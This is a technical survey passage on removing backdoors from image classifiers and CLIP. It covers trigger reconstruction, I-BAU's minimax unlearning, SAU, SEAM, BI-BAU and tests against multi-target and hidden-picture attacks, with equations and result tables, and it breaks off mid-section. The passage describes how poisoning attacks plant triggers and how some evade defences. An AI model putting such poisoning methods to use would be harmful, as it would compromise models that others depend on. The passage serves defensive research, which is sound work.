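The Trojan results suggest that many patterns can activate the same backdoor. If so, training on one reconstruction might leave the others working. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces BAERASER, which recovers a whole distribution of triggers by training a generator to turn random noise into patterns. The generator's objective rewards patterns that send clean images to the target class. It also rewards variety (high entropy), because otherwise the generator could produce the same pattern every time.

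BAERASER then samples triggers from the generator, stamps them on clean images and raises the loss on the target class. Because this loss has no upper limit, the method also trains on unstamped clean images and penalises large changes to the weights. This resembles ABL's last step, but uses generated triggers instead of isolated images and adds a safeguard for the rest of the model.

Later methods look for the backdoor's effect inside the network, which avoids having to describe the trigger in pixels. That helps with triggers such as warps, which a mask and a pattern describe badly. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* searches for the smallest change to the internal features that sends clean images to a given class. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector that enters the final layer, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are that layer's weights and bias for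 class $k$, the search for class $t$ is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_t\cdot(h(x)+\delta)+b_t \;\ge\; w_k\cdot(h(x)+\delta)+b_k$$

for every clean image $x$ and every other class $k$. The final layer is linear, so this is a convex problem with a single best solution, whereas Neural Cleanse's search can get stuck on a poor one. The method flags a class whose $\delta$ is unusually small, then uses that change during fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

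*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) also works on internal features. It represents each class by a prototype, the typical pattern of activity its images produce, and uses the prototypes to work out the direction in which the trigger moves an image. Fine-tuning then penalises movement in that direction. The method is meant to handle triggers that are ordinary objects, such as sunglasses, as well as patches and blends.

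*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) edits the weights of CLIP, a large model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on triggered images with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's gives the direction of the backdoor, and the defender moves the original the opposite way:

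$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - a\,(\theta_{\text{copy}} - \theta)$$

The number $a$ sets how far to move the weights. This works to the extent that the backdoor's directions in the weights are separate from those of the model's other abilities. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to reconstruct one first, so the method has the weaknesses of that search too.

### The assumption that target classes stand out

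Neural Cleanse and the search over internal features both identify the target by comparing classes, which works only if most classes are not backdoor targets. Suppose an attacker gives five of the ten classes in the earlier example their own triggers, and the mask sizes become 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The median is then 38 and the MAD is 25.5. The smallest mask gets an index of only 0.7, so the method flags nothing, although it has found five tiny triggers. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, detection became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets.

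Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class, because it searches for one patch that makes the classifier assign them all to the same class. If the target depends on the image's true class, such a patch may not exist. The defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but with 43 classes that takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

ABL relies on a similar regularity, though it doesn't compare classes. The ABL paper lists two weaknesses of backdoors that the method exploits: the network learns them quickly, and each is tied to a particular target class. A trigger whose target depends on the image's original class reduces both weaknesses, since it is harder to learn and has no single target. Methods that search for a harmful change and repair the model in the same loop can skip identifying a target class.

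## Unlearning when the trigger is unknown

Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), developed by Zeng and colleagues, alternates between finding the small input change that harms the model most and training the model to withstand it.

### The objective behind I-BAU

Suppose the trigger adds a pattern $\delta$ to an image. A repaired model should still give each clean image $x_i$ its true class $y_i$ when the pattern is present. With $\ell$ for the usual cross-entropy loss, the quantity to lower is

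$$J(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The defender doesn't know $\delta$, but can assume that its size is at most some number $C$. They then look for the pattern within that limit that raises the loss most, and change the weights to lower the loss there:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\; J(\delta,\theta)$$

If the real trigger is within the limit, it is one of the candidates, so its loss can't exceed the highest loss among them. Driving that highest loss close to zero therefore also protects the clean images against the real trigger. The search raises the loss on the correct label because the defender doesn't know the target label. Neural Cleanse fits the same formula, but it finishes its search before retraining.

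Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a model against small changes to its input, looks similar but gives every image its own perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le C}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Perturbations tailored to each image do at least as much damage as a single shared one. Adversarial training therefore protects against the backdoor too, but it makes the model resist many unrelated changes, which tends to reduce accuracy.

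### Why simple alternation is unstable

The obvious way to solve the I-BAU problem is to find the worst shared pattern, take a training step against it, and start again. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times on a BadNets model. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly and erratically, and varied widely between runs.

The paper attributes this failure to two problems. First, the existing method for finding a shared pattern computes a perturbation for each image and adds them together, so some of them cancel out. Second, the training step treats the pattern as fixed, which gives the right gradient only if the search has found the true maximum, and it rarely does with a neural network.

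I-BAU corrects the gradient for an unfinished search. The pattern $\delta$ depends on the weights, so a change in the weights affects the loss both directly and through the pattern:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big) = \nabla_\theta J + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta J$$

Simple alternation uses only $\nabla_\theta J$. At a true peak inside the limit, $\nabla_\delta J$ is zero and nothing is lost. When the search stops early, the other term matters. To estimate it, I-BAU differentiates the condition for a peak, $\nabla_\delta J = 0$, which gives

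$$\frac{d\delta}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta} J\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta} J$$

The corrected gradient is the "implicit hypergradient" in the method's name. The formula for $d\delta/d\theta$ strictly holds only at a peak, but it can help elsewhere too. For example, if $\theta$ and $\delta are single numbers and $J = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, the worst $\delta$ equals $\theta$, the worst loss is $\theta^2/2$, and its gradient is $\theta$. If the search stops halfway, at $\delta = \theta/2$, the direct term is $\theta/2$. The formula gives $d\delta/d\theta = 1$, and the remaining slope $\nabla_\delta J$ is $\theta/2$, so the correction adds the missing $\theta/2$. The result is exact here because $J$ is quadratic, but it is an approximation for a neural network.

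The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Set $\delta$ to zero.
2. Take several gradient steps that raise the average loss over the clean images, keeping $\delta$ within the limit.
3. Estimate the correction with a few rounds of an iterative solver (the experiments used five), which avoids computing the full matrix of second derivatives.
4. Add the direct term and the correction, and move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
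5. Start the next round with the updated model.

### What the theorems assume

Zeng and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated gradient shrinks as step 2 runs for longer. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex in $\delta$, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. This seems backwards, because a search that climbs needs a single peak, as in the example above. A neural network's loss has neither shape, so the theorem is at best a rough guide to the algorithm's behaviour.

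Two further theorems ask whether a model that resists the pattern on the clean set will also resist it on new images. The version for linear models assumes limits on the size of the weights ($C_\theta$) and of the images ($\chi$). With probability at least $1-\xi$, the error on new images with the pattern is at most

$$\hat{R} + \frac{2C_\theta(\chi + C)}{\sqrt{n}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}$$

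where $\hat{R}$ is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong, or only narrowly right, when the pattern is present. The corresponding bound for adversarial training has an extra factor that grows with the number of pixels, so robustness to a shared pattern should carry over to new images more easily. The guarantee is still loose. With 100 clean images and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.37, which allows more than a third of new images to be wrong.

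The version for neural networks also assumes bounded weight matrices and activation functions that can't amplify their input without limit. Zeng and colleagues conclude from it that more clean images give better protection. The published formula doesn't support this, because one of its constants grows with $\sqrt{n}$ and cancels the gain. In their experiments, however, the gap between training and test error after repair did shrink, from 1.67 points with 500 clean images to 0.35 with 5,000, which supports the conclusion.

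### Results against a single target

Zeng and colleagues ran their main tests on the backdoored models from their NAD comparison. They used 5,000 clean images and limited the pattern's Euclidean length to $C = 10$, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 ASR before | CIFAR-10 ASR after | CIFAR-10 accuracy after | GTSRB ASR after | GTSRB accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.28% | 12.30% | 83.35% | 3.32% | 99.38% |
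| Blend | 99.78% | 12.96% | 82.30% | 5.01% | 98.89% |
| $\ell_0$ invisible | 100% | 9.54% | 84.08% | 0.42% | 99.24% |
| $\ell_2$ invisible | 100% | 7.48% | 83.48% | 0.45% | 97.75% |
| Smooth | 99.24% | 18.30% | 83.46% | 0.22% | 98.96% |
| Trojan square | 99.66% | 9.82% | 83.18% | 5.11% | 99.04% |
| Trojan watermark | 99.96% | 3.42% | 83.58% | 2.55% | 99.44% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 85% before the repair (84.94% for BadNets), and I-BAU lowered it by one to three points. Its main strength is consistency across attacks. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR further on BadNets, to 8.76%, but left it at 33.96% for Blend and 46.88% for the smooth trigger. I-BAU was also faster, taking an average of 7 seconds to bring the ASR below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

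It is less clear whether the backdoor is gone. The 10% benchmark that Zeng and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 is too lenient if the test leaves out images of the target class. The 3.42% for the Trojan watermark suggests that those images were left out. A model with 83% accuracy and no backdoor should then score about 2%, so several of these models probably kept part of the backdoor.

I-BAU also worked against two attacks whose triggers don't add a fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR from 99.62% to 10.80% for WaNet and from 99.20% to 9.58% for an input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points or less in both cases.

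### Shared Adversarial Unlearning

I-BAU searches for one pattern that works on all images, so it has no guarantee against triggers that vary from image to image. To address this, *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to a separate perturbation for each image, but unlearns only the perturbations that could be related to the backdoor.

An adversarial example is an image with a small added change that makes a model misclassify it. SAU keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and looks for adversarial examples that both the copy and the model under repair assign to the same wrong class. For example, the backdoored model might classify a cat image with the trigger as an airplane. If the trigger still works after the repair, the repaired model makes the same mistake, so the image is a shared adversarial example. A change that makes only the repaired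 model misclassify the image, or makes the two models choose different wrong classes, can't be a trigger that worked before and still works.

Wei and colleagues turn this into a bound:

$$R_{\text{backdoor}} \;\le\; R_{\text{sub}} \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}$$

All three are shares of the clean images outside the target class. $R_{\text{backdoor}}$ counts the images that the trigger sends to the target class, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ counts those for which at least one allowed change causes an error. For $R_{\text{sub}}$, an image on which the trigger worked in the original model counts only if it has a shared adversarial example, while any other image counts if it has any adversarial example. The bound requires the trigger's change to be one of the allowed changes. A defender can't tell which images the trigger worked on, so SAU treats all the clean images as if the trigger had worked on them, and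 its objective therefore only approximates $R_{\text{sub}}$.

For each image, SAU searches for a change that raises the loss of both models and keeps their outputs close together. It then trains the model on the clean images with their usual labels, and on each altered image with the loss

$$L = -\log\big(1 - p_{\tilde y}(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $\tilde y$ is the wrong class chosen by the frozen copy and $p_{\tilde y}$ is the probability that the model under repair gives it. If that probability is 90%, the loss is 2.3, and at 10% it is 0.1. The loss can't go below zero, so training can't push it down indefinitely as it can with the reversed loss in Anti-Backdoor Learning. But the loss rewards the model for leaving $\tilde y$, whether it moves to the true class or to another wrong one.

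The effect shows up in robust accuracy. These CIFAR-10 results use PreAct-ResNet-18, 10% poisoning and 2,500 clean images:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% | 1.53% | 88.81% | 89.31% |
| Blend | 99.92% | 6.14% | 64.89% | 90.96% |
| Input-aware | 98.26% | 1.27% | 88.54% | 91.59% |
| Low-frequency | 99.28% | 4.18% | 81.54% | 90.32% |
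| SIG | 98.27% | 1.67% | 57.96% | 88.56% |

For SIG, the ASR is near zero, but the model assigns about 40% of the striped images to a wrong class other than the target. The stripes may make the images hard to recognise, or the model may misclassify them because the loss doesn't train it to predict their true class.

Wei and colleagues also swapped each half of SAU for its counterpart in ordinary adversarial training. They ran the four combinations five times each on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes:

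| Altered images | Training loss | BadNets accuracy / ASR | Blend accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU | 50.60% / 0.27% | 51.47% / 0.02% |
| Shared | Ordinary | 37.21% / 0.30% | 38.35% / 1.77% |
| Ordinary | SAU | 53.05% / 28.57% | 53.16% / 69.22% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.66% / 2.48% | 46.39% / 38.03% |

Searching for shared examples removes the backdoor, while SAU's loss preserves accuracy. Even with half the training images poisoned, the attack success rate after repair was only 2.31% for BadNets and 4.63% for Blend.

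SAU failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where its search could change each pixel value by up to 0.2 but the largest change WaNet made to an image averaged 0.348. SAU worked on CIFAR-10, where that average was 0.172. These results seem consistent with the bound's assumption, but SAU also removed the BadNets backdoor, whose white square can change a dark pixel by almost 1, far outside the limit. Unlearning small changes can evidently weaken the response to larger ones, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

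### Selective amnesia

I-BAU and SAU search for something that resembles the trigger. SEAM, introduced in *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), works without this search. It trains the model on wrong labels to make it forget everything, then teaches it the main task again. BCU is similar but resets a share of the weights instead of training on wrong labels.

It needs two separate sets of clean images:

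1. Give every image in the forgetting set a random wrong label and train for one epoch. Repeat with new random labels until accuracy on the correct labels falls below $2/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes that is 20%. The threshold is capped at 60%, which matters when there are only two or three classes.
2. Train on the recovery set with correct labels until accuracy on it reaches 97% of the original model's accuracy.

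The method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old task abruptly when it learns a new one. Zhu, Tang and colleagues analyse it by treating the network as linear in its weights around their current values. The amount by which training changes the model's outputs on any images $X$ is then

$$\Delta(X) = \| M_X\, r \|^2, \qquad r = y_F - f(X_F)$$

Here $X_F$ are the images in the forgetting set, $y_F$ are their new labels, and $M_X$ depends on the images but not on the labels. The residual $r$ is the difference between the labels and the model's predictions. Fine-tuning on correct labels changes the model little because $r$ is nearly zero, whereas wrong labels make $r$ as large as possible.

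They conclude from this that random wrong labels cause the most forgetting a defender can achieve without knowing the trigger. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because $M_X$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the largest residual doesn't have to produce the largest change on triggered images. Still, the practical prediction held up in a small test. They took a CIFAR-10 model with 92% accuracy and a 99% ASR and trained it for one epoch on 1,000 clean images, giving wrong labels to between 100 and all 1,000 of them. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and ASR both fell almost to zero, with ASR falling slightly faster.

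The model must then recover its normal behaviour without recovering the backdoor. In the linear analysis, training on the recovery set mostly changes the model's outputs on images whose internal features resemble those of the recovery set. Clean test images have similar features, while triggered images are assumed to have different ones. This assumption is the weak point of the argument, because some attacks deliberately give triggered images the same features as clean ones.

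On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and handwritten digits, SEAM used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery (50 and 5,000 images for CIFAR-10). Zhu, Tang and colleagues measure success by Fidelity, which is the clean accuracy after repair minus the attack success rate after repair, divided by the clean accuracy before repair. With clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set, they report that SEAM reached a Fidelity of around 90% in less than a minute. Neural Cleanse, NAD and a pruning method scored between 50% and a little over 70% and took about an hour.

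The same fidelity score can reflect either lost accuracy or a backdoor that still partly works. If a model starts with 92% accuracy, a fidelity of 90% could mean 83% accuracy and no backdoor, or 92% accuracy and an attack success rate of 9%.

### What complete unlearning would require

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the same linear approximation to ask what kind of training would remove a backdoor completely. They describe the model as learning three tasks in sequence: clean, backdoor and unlearning. This is the setting of continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another.

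In reality, a network learns the first two tasks at the same time, and it learns the backdoor faster. To test whether the order matters, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger in three ways: both tasks together, the backdoor first, and the clean task first. All three runs ended with similar accuracy and ASR. This reasonably supports the simplification, but the test covers only one attack and one network.

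Let $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$ be the weights after the clean, backdoor and unlearning tasks. Unlearning is complete if the repaired model matches the clean one on both kinds of image:

$$f_{\theta_u}(x) = f_{\theta_c}(x) \quad \text{for every clean image and every triggered image}$$

This is a stricter goal than a low ASR, because a model that sends triggered images to other wrong classes fails it.

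In the linear approximation, the remaining difference on an image $x$ is the product of the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ with the total change in weights:

$$f_{\theta_u}(x) - f_{\theta_c}(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot\big[(\theta_u-\theta_b) + (\theta_b-\theta_c)\big]$$

For triggered images, this is zero if unlearning exactly reverses the step that planted the backdoor. The backdoor step is assumed not to affect clean images, so unlearning should not affect them either. Zhu, Wei and colleagues therefore want the gradients of the unlearning task to be parallel to the backdoor step $\theta_b - \theta_c$, with an opposing effect, and perpendicular to the direction in which the model learned the clean task. They call these conditions necessary, but exact reversal is only sufficient, because the equation just requires the product to be zero and other weight changes could achieve that.

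The defender can't compute these directions without the clean model. A second result restates the conditions in terms of images. An altered image is suitable for unlearning if the clean model would assign it to its true class and the backdoored model assigns it to the target class, as with a genuine triggered image.

The theory also predicts that a backdoor is hard to remove when the attack makes the clean and backdoor tasks overlap, because reversing one task then damages the other. The researchers say that such attacks have low orthogonality, and give SIG, Refool and Narcissus as examples.

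### How BI-BAU works

Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU) has to find suitable altered images without the clean model that determines which images are suitable. It uses expectation-maximisation, which estimates two interdependent unknowns by holding each fixed in turn while estimating the other. Here the unknowns are the altered images and the clean model's weights. The current, partly repaired model serves as the estimate of the clean one.

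In the expectation step, the defender holds the current model $f_\theta$ fixed and looks for a change $\delta$ to each clean image outside the target class $y_t$. Writing $\tilde x = x+\delta$ and $f_b$ for a frozen copy of the backdoored model, the search maximises

$$-\,\ell\big(f_b(\tilde x),\,y_t\big) \;-\; \lambda_1 L_{\text{keep}} \;+\; \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}$$

The opening term rewards changes that make the backdoored model choose the target class. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is a distillation loss that keeps the image recognisable: the current model should give $\tilde x$ its true label, and outputs similar to those of the backdoored model on the unaltered image. $L_{\text{align}}$ applies the conditions on direction to the features entering the final layer. With $z$ for those features and $w_b$ and $w$ for the final-layer weights of the backdoored and current models,

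$$L_{\text{align}} = \big\langle z(\tilde x) - z(x),\; w_b - w\big\rangle - \cos\!\Big(\beta + k\,\frac{\pi}{2}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the change in features and the original features. With $k = 1$, the cosine term favours a right angle, which interferes least with the clean task. Lower values of $k$ allow a stronger resemblance to the backdoor.

In the maximisation step, the defender holds the altered images fixed and updates the weights. The model trains on clean and altered images with their true labels, plus two penalties:

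$$\gamma_1\,\frac{1}{1 + (\theta_b-\theta)^\top F_u(\theta_b-\theta)} \;+\; \gamma_2\,(\theta_b-\theta)^\top F_c(\theta_b-\theta)$$

The matrices $F_u$ and $F_c$ measure how important the weights are to the altered and the clean images, respectively. The $\gamma_1$ penalty falls as weights important to the altered images move away from their backdoored values. The $\gamma_2$ penalty discourages movement in weights important to the clean images. Selective Synaptic Dampening compares importance in much the same way but needs real poisoned images.

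BI-BAU's search is nearly the reverse of SAU's. SAU searches for altered images that the model under repair still misclassifies, while BI-BAU searches for images that this model already classifies correctly and only the backdoored copy misclassifies.

If the defender doesn't know the target class, they replace the first term with $+\,\ell(f_b(\tilde x), y)$, which rewards any wrong answer from the backdoored model. They also use all the clean images instead of leaving out one class.

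### BI-BAU's results

Zhu, Wei and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-18 with 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. ISSBA is another attack that uses a different trigger for each image, and BI-BAU is the version for when the target is unknown.

| Attack | ASR, I-BAU | ASR, SAU | ASR, BI-BAU | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.50% | 2.40% | 1.10% | 90.00% | 88.06% |
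| Blend | 46.40% | 8.00% | 0.20% | 90.98% | 88.27% |
| WaNet | 2.80% | 1.82% | 1.20% | 87.28% | 86.63% |
| Refool | 12.30% | 3.10% | 4.10% | 91.25% | 87.24% |
| Input-aware | 4.30% | 6.80% | 0.60% | 91.96% | 88.73% |
| ISSBA | 9.60% | 12.10% | 1.40% | 88.18% | 85.33% |
| SIG | 93.62% | 35.22% | 0.51% | 88.81% | 78.29% |
| Narcissus | 99.68% | 10.30% | 2.24% | 91.18% | 82.30% |
| Average | 33.77% | 9.96% | 1.41% | 89.91% | 85.60% |

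BI-BAU's average ASR is about what ordinary errors would produce in a ten-class model with 86% accuracy. As the theory predicts, the repair reduces accuracy most when the clean and backdoor tasks overlap, by about ten points for SIG and nine for Narcissus. Knowing the target didn't help, since the version that uses it had the same average accuracy and a higher ASR, 4.80%.

I-BAU's failure against SIG should be read with some caution. In a 2023 test by Wei and colleagues, the ASR after repair was 1.28%, compared with 93.62% here. That test poisoned 10% of the training data and this one 2.5%, and the networks also differ slightly. I-BAU's results evidently depend a great deal on the set-up.

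Results on the other datasets are more mixed. BTI-DBF, a rival method included here, reconstructs triggers by separating them from an image's normal features.

| Method | Tiny ImageNet ASR | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.35% | 47.20% | 86.80% | 96.66% |
| I-BAU | 46.45% | 37.00% | 39.93% | 95.61% |
| SAU | 21.96% | 37.84% | 12.10% | 94.88% |
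| BTI-DBF | 1.40% | 41.15% | 6.91% | 97.15% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 4.39% | 41.07% | 3.53% | 93.87% |

The paper reports that BI-BAU averages a 1.90% attack success rate (ASR) and 39.78% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but its results for the eight attacks average 4.39% and 41.07%. By the latter averages, BTI-DBF removed more of the backdoor at the same accuracy. On GTSRB, BI-BAU had the lowest average ASR but lost almost three percentage points of accuracy. SIG was the hardest attack to remove there, with a remaining ASR of 17.88%.

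The researchers also tested two versions of CLIP. When they attached a CIFAR-10 classifier to its image encoder, BI-BAU lowered the average ASR over ten attacks from 85.37% to 5.40%, but also reduced accuracy from 95.17% to 87.11%. Against Blend, accuracy fell to 73.03%. For standard CLIP, they replaced the classification loss with CLIP's matching loss and updated only the image encoder, using 50,000 captioned images. They report low ASRs against BadNets and against BadCLIP, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, with some loss of accuracy. CleanCLIP, an earlier defence for this kind of model, left BadCLIP with an ASR of 92.12%.

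These results are probably optimistic, because Zhu, Wei and colleagues changed BI-BAU's settings to suit each attack. They set $k$ to 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for SIG and Narcissus. For the harder attacks they also raised the learning rate fivefold and made the penalty that protects clean accuracy 100 times weaker. A defender would have to guess these settings. Raising $k$ tended to improve accuracy but leave more of the backdoor, so a wrong guess in either direction does harm. The researchers also built an attack that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of the target class. BI-BAU still lowered its ASR to between 2% and 10%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 75%.

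BI-BAU mainly claims that other repairs hide a backdoor that an attacker can later reactivate. Checking this claim requires a different kind of test.

### Choosing the limits and when to stop

**Norm bound.** Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU with several limits on the Euclidean length of the image change, against a Trojan watermark on GTSRB whose length was 8.7. Limits above 8.7 worked well, and even removing the limit barely affected accuracy, so they recommend a generous one. The right limit depends on the size of the image. A length of 10, spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image, changes each value by 0.18, but over a 224×224 image it changes each value by only 0.03. A generous limit is also riskier for SAU and BI-BAU, which tailor the change to each image. If the limit is too loose, they could turn a cat into something that really looks like a dog, and the model would then have to learn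 the wrong label for it. SAU's limit was 0.2 per value and BI-BAU's was about 0.1.

One round of I-BAU was usually enough against an attack with a single target, but attacks with several targets took many more. Stopping at the first improvement can leave part of the backdoor in place. Against an attack that hides its trigger during training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 11.10% after 20 rounds and 0.23% after 90, with almost the same accuracy. Training BI-BAU for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes.

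**Clean data.** Zeng and colleagues reduced I-BAU's clean set in tests against the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10, starting from a model with 84.92% accuracy:

| Clean images | ASR after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 6.96% | 82.21% |
| 500 | 5.20% | 80.07% |
| 100 | 4.00% | 76.9% |

With fewer images, the repair still worked but did more damage. I-BAU's result is impressive given that Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 99.92% with 100 images. However, this was the trigger that I-BAU removed most thoroughly in the main CIFAR-10 tests, and Zeng and colleagues note that it finds optimised triggers like this one more easily. A set of 2,500 images is safer. The defender also needs held-out images to measure accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the estimate is four percentage points with 100 held-out images and just under two with 500.

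Published experiments often decide when to stop unlearning using information a defender wouldn't have. Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's CIFAR-10 results at the point where its accuracy had fallen to that of the best competing method. A defender can instead set a maximum acceptable drop in accuracy, but this doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone. Following I-BAU's objective, they can also check the loss on held-out clean images under the worst pattern they can find. If that loss stays high, the model is still vulnerable and training should continue. If it is low, the search may have missed the worst pattern, so the defender should repeat it from several random starting points and with more steps before stopping. SEAM's two thresholds are easy to apply because they need only clean accuracy, but the recovery threshold is measured on the same images the model is training on. A model can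 reach it by memorising a small recovery set, so a separate held-out set is a better guide.

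## Evidence on several triggers with different targets

An attacker can defeat Neural Cleanse by giving many classes their own triggers. NAD, I-BAU and SAU don't need to know which classes are targets, so in principle they should work against such attacks, but the evidence is mixed. Three experiments tested NAD against attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10. In the first, the resulting model was somewhat less accurate and showed little sign of the backdoors. In the second, the model was too inaccurate to use. In the third, it was fairly accurate but kept most of its backdoors. Only the first experiment also tested I-BAU.

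### Seven triggers for seven classes

In 2021, Zeng and colleagues put the seven triggers from their single-target tests into one model and gave each a different target. They made seven copies of the training set, added a different trigger to 20% of the images in each copy, and trained on all the copies together. For CIFAR-10, this makes 350,000 images, and each trigger appears on 10,000 of them, or 2.9%. Most pictures also appear several times with their correct labels. The defender had 5,000 clean images.

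DeepInspect and TABOR, like Neural Cleanse, reconstruct triggers and retrain the model on them. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the model. The attack success rates (ASR) are averages over the seven triggers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.37% | 85.96% | 99.37% | 97.18% |
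| Neural Cleanse | no trigger found | – | 10.87% | 68.72% |
| TABOR | 40.68% | 84.04% | 11.89% | 76.38% |
| DeepInspect | 30.37% | 83.74% | 7.21% | 99.33% |
| Fine-pruning | 73.18% | 83.42% | 9.38% | 99.36% |
| NAD | 10.93% | 77.38% | 11.59% | 10.83% |
| I-BAU | 12.96% | 77.44% | 4.18% | 99.09% |

Seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes were targets, which explains why Neural Cleanse found nothing on that dataset. On GTSRB, seven of the 43 classes were targets, few enough to stand out, and all three reconstruction methods removed much of the backdoor. But Neural Cleanse still left the Blend trigger with an ASR of 46.89% and lowered the model's accuracy by almost 30 points.

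An average ASR can hide complete failures on individual triggers. Fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 lowered the ASR of BadNets and the smooth trigger below 10% but left the other five above 96%. A defender who tested the repaired model only with the BadNets white square would wrongly think it was safe.

NAD did better against the seven triggers together than against the same triggers one at a time. In the single-target tests on CIFAR-10, its ASR averaged 15.4% and its accuracy only 64.3%. The difference is probably due to the share of training images carrying each trigger, which fell from 20% to 2.9%. NAD also did much less damage in the single-target tests when the poisoning rate was lower. Fine-pruning on GTSRB fits this explanation too, leaving an average ASR of 62.7% against single triggers and 9.38% against all seven. Having more triggers doesn't necessarily make a backdoor harder to remove if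 each trigger appears in fewer training images.

With several triggers, I-BAU lost about 8.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.7 against single triggers. Part of that loss arose because Zeng and colleagues kept training I-BAU until its accuracy matched NAD's. Some of it may be due to the number of triggers. I-BAU searches for one harmful pattern per round, so it probably has to deal with the triggers a few at a time, and each extra round could damage the model further.

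### What the remaining success rates mean

To judge whether I-BAU removed the backdoors, we need to compare the ASR after I-BAU with that of a model without a backdoor. The results for individual triggers help with this comparison. The last column gives the share of GTSRB's standard test set in each target class.

| Trigger | Target class | NAD, CIFAR-10 | I-BAU, CIFAR-10 | I-BAU, GTSRB | Target's share of GTSRB test set |
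|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 9 | 18.38% | 11.48% | 1.78% | 3.80% |
| Trojan square | 2 | 11.94% | 10.80% | 5.68% | 5.94% |
| BadNets | 0 | 13.32% | 18.64% | 0.72% | 0.48% |
| Smooth | 1 | 8.38% | 15.22% | 5.65% | 5.70% |
| Blend | 3 | 8.46% | 18.24% | 3.76% | 3.56% |
| $\ell_0$ invisible | 4 | 9.88% | 9.46% | 5.25% | 5.23% |
| $\ell_2$ invisible | 5 | 6.16% | 6.92% | 6.46% | 4.99% |
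| Average | | 10.93% | 12.96% | 4.18% | 4.24% |

On GTSRB, I-BAU's remaining ASR closely follows how common each target class is. An accurate model with no backdoor would produce this pattern if the test included images that already belong to the target class. Most likely, then, the test included such images and I-BAU removed almost all of the seven backdoors. This is an inference from the numbers, and the watermark result doesn't fit it well.

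If the CIFAR-10 test worked the same way, its expected ASR is 10%. NAD and I-BAU are both close to that on average, although I-BAU's 18% for BadNets and Blend suggests it only partly removed those two backdoors. Some of the single-target results on CIFAR-10 suggest instead that the test excluded target-class images. The expected ASR would then be about 2.5%, and most of the triggers would still be partly working.

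NAD's ASR on GTSRB doesn't mean much, because the model classified only 10.83% of clean images correctly. Clean accuracy had already collapsed under NAD on this dataset in the single-target tests, so having several targets didn't cause the collapse.

### Five targets with hidden pictures as triggers

*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary training pictures of the target class as triggers. For example, the attacker converts a picture of a truck to greyscale, uses a neural network to hide it faintly inside a picture of a frog, and labels the result "truck". The frog picture looks unchanged. Each of the $N$ target classes has $M$ hidden pictures, any one of which is enough to activate the backdoor. With five targets and ten pictures per target, the model has fifty triggers.

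The defender ran NAD with 5% of the training data as the clean set:

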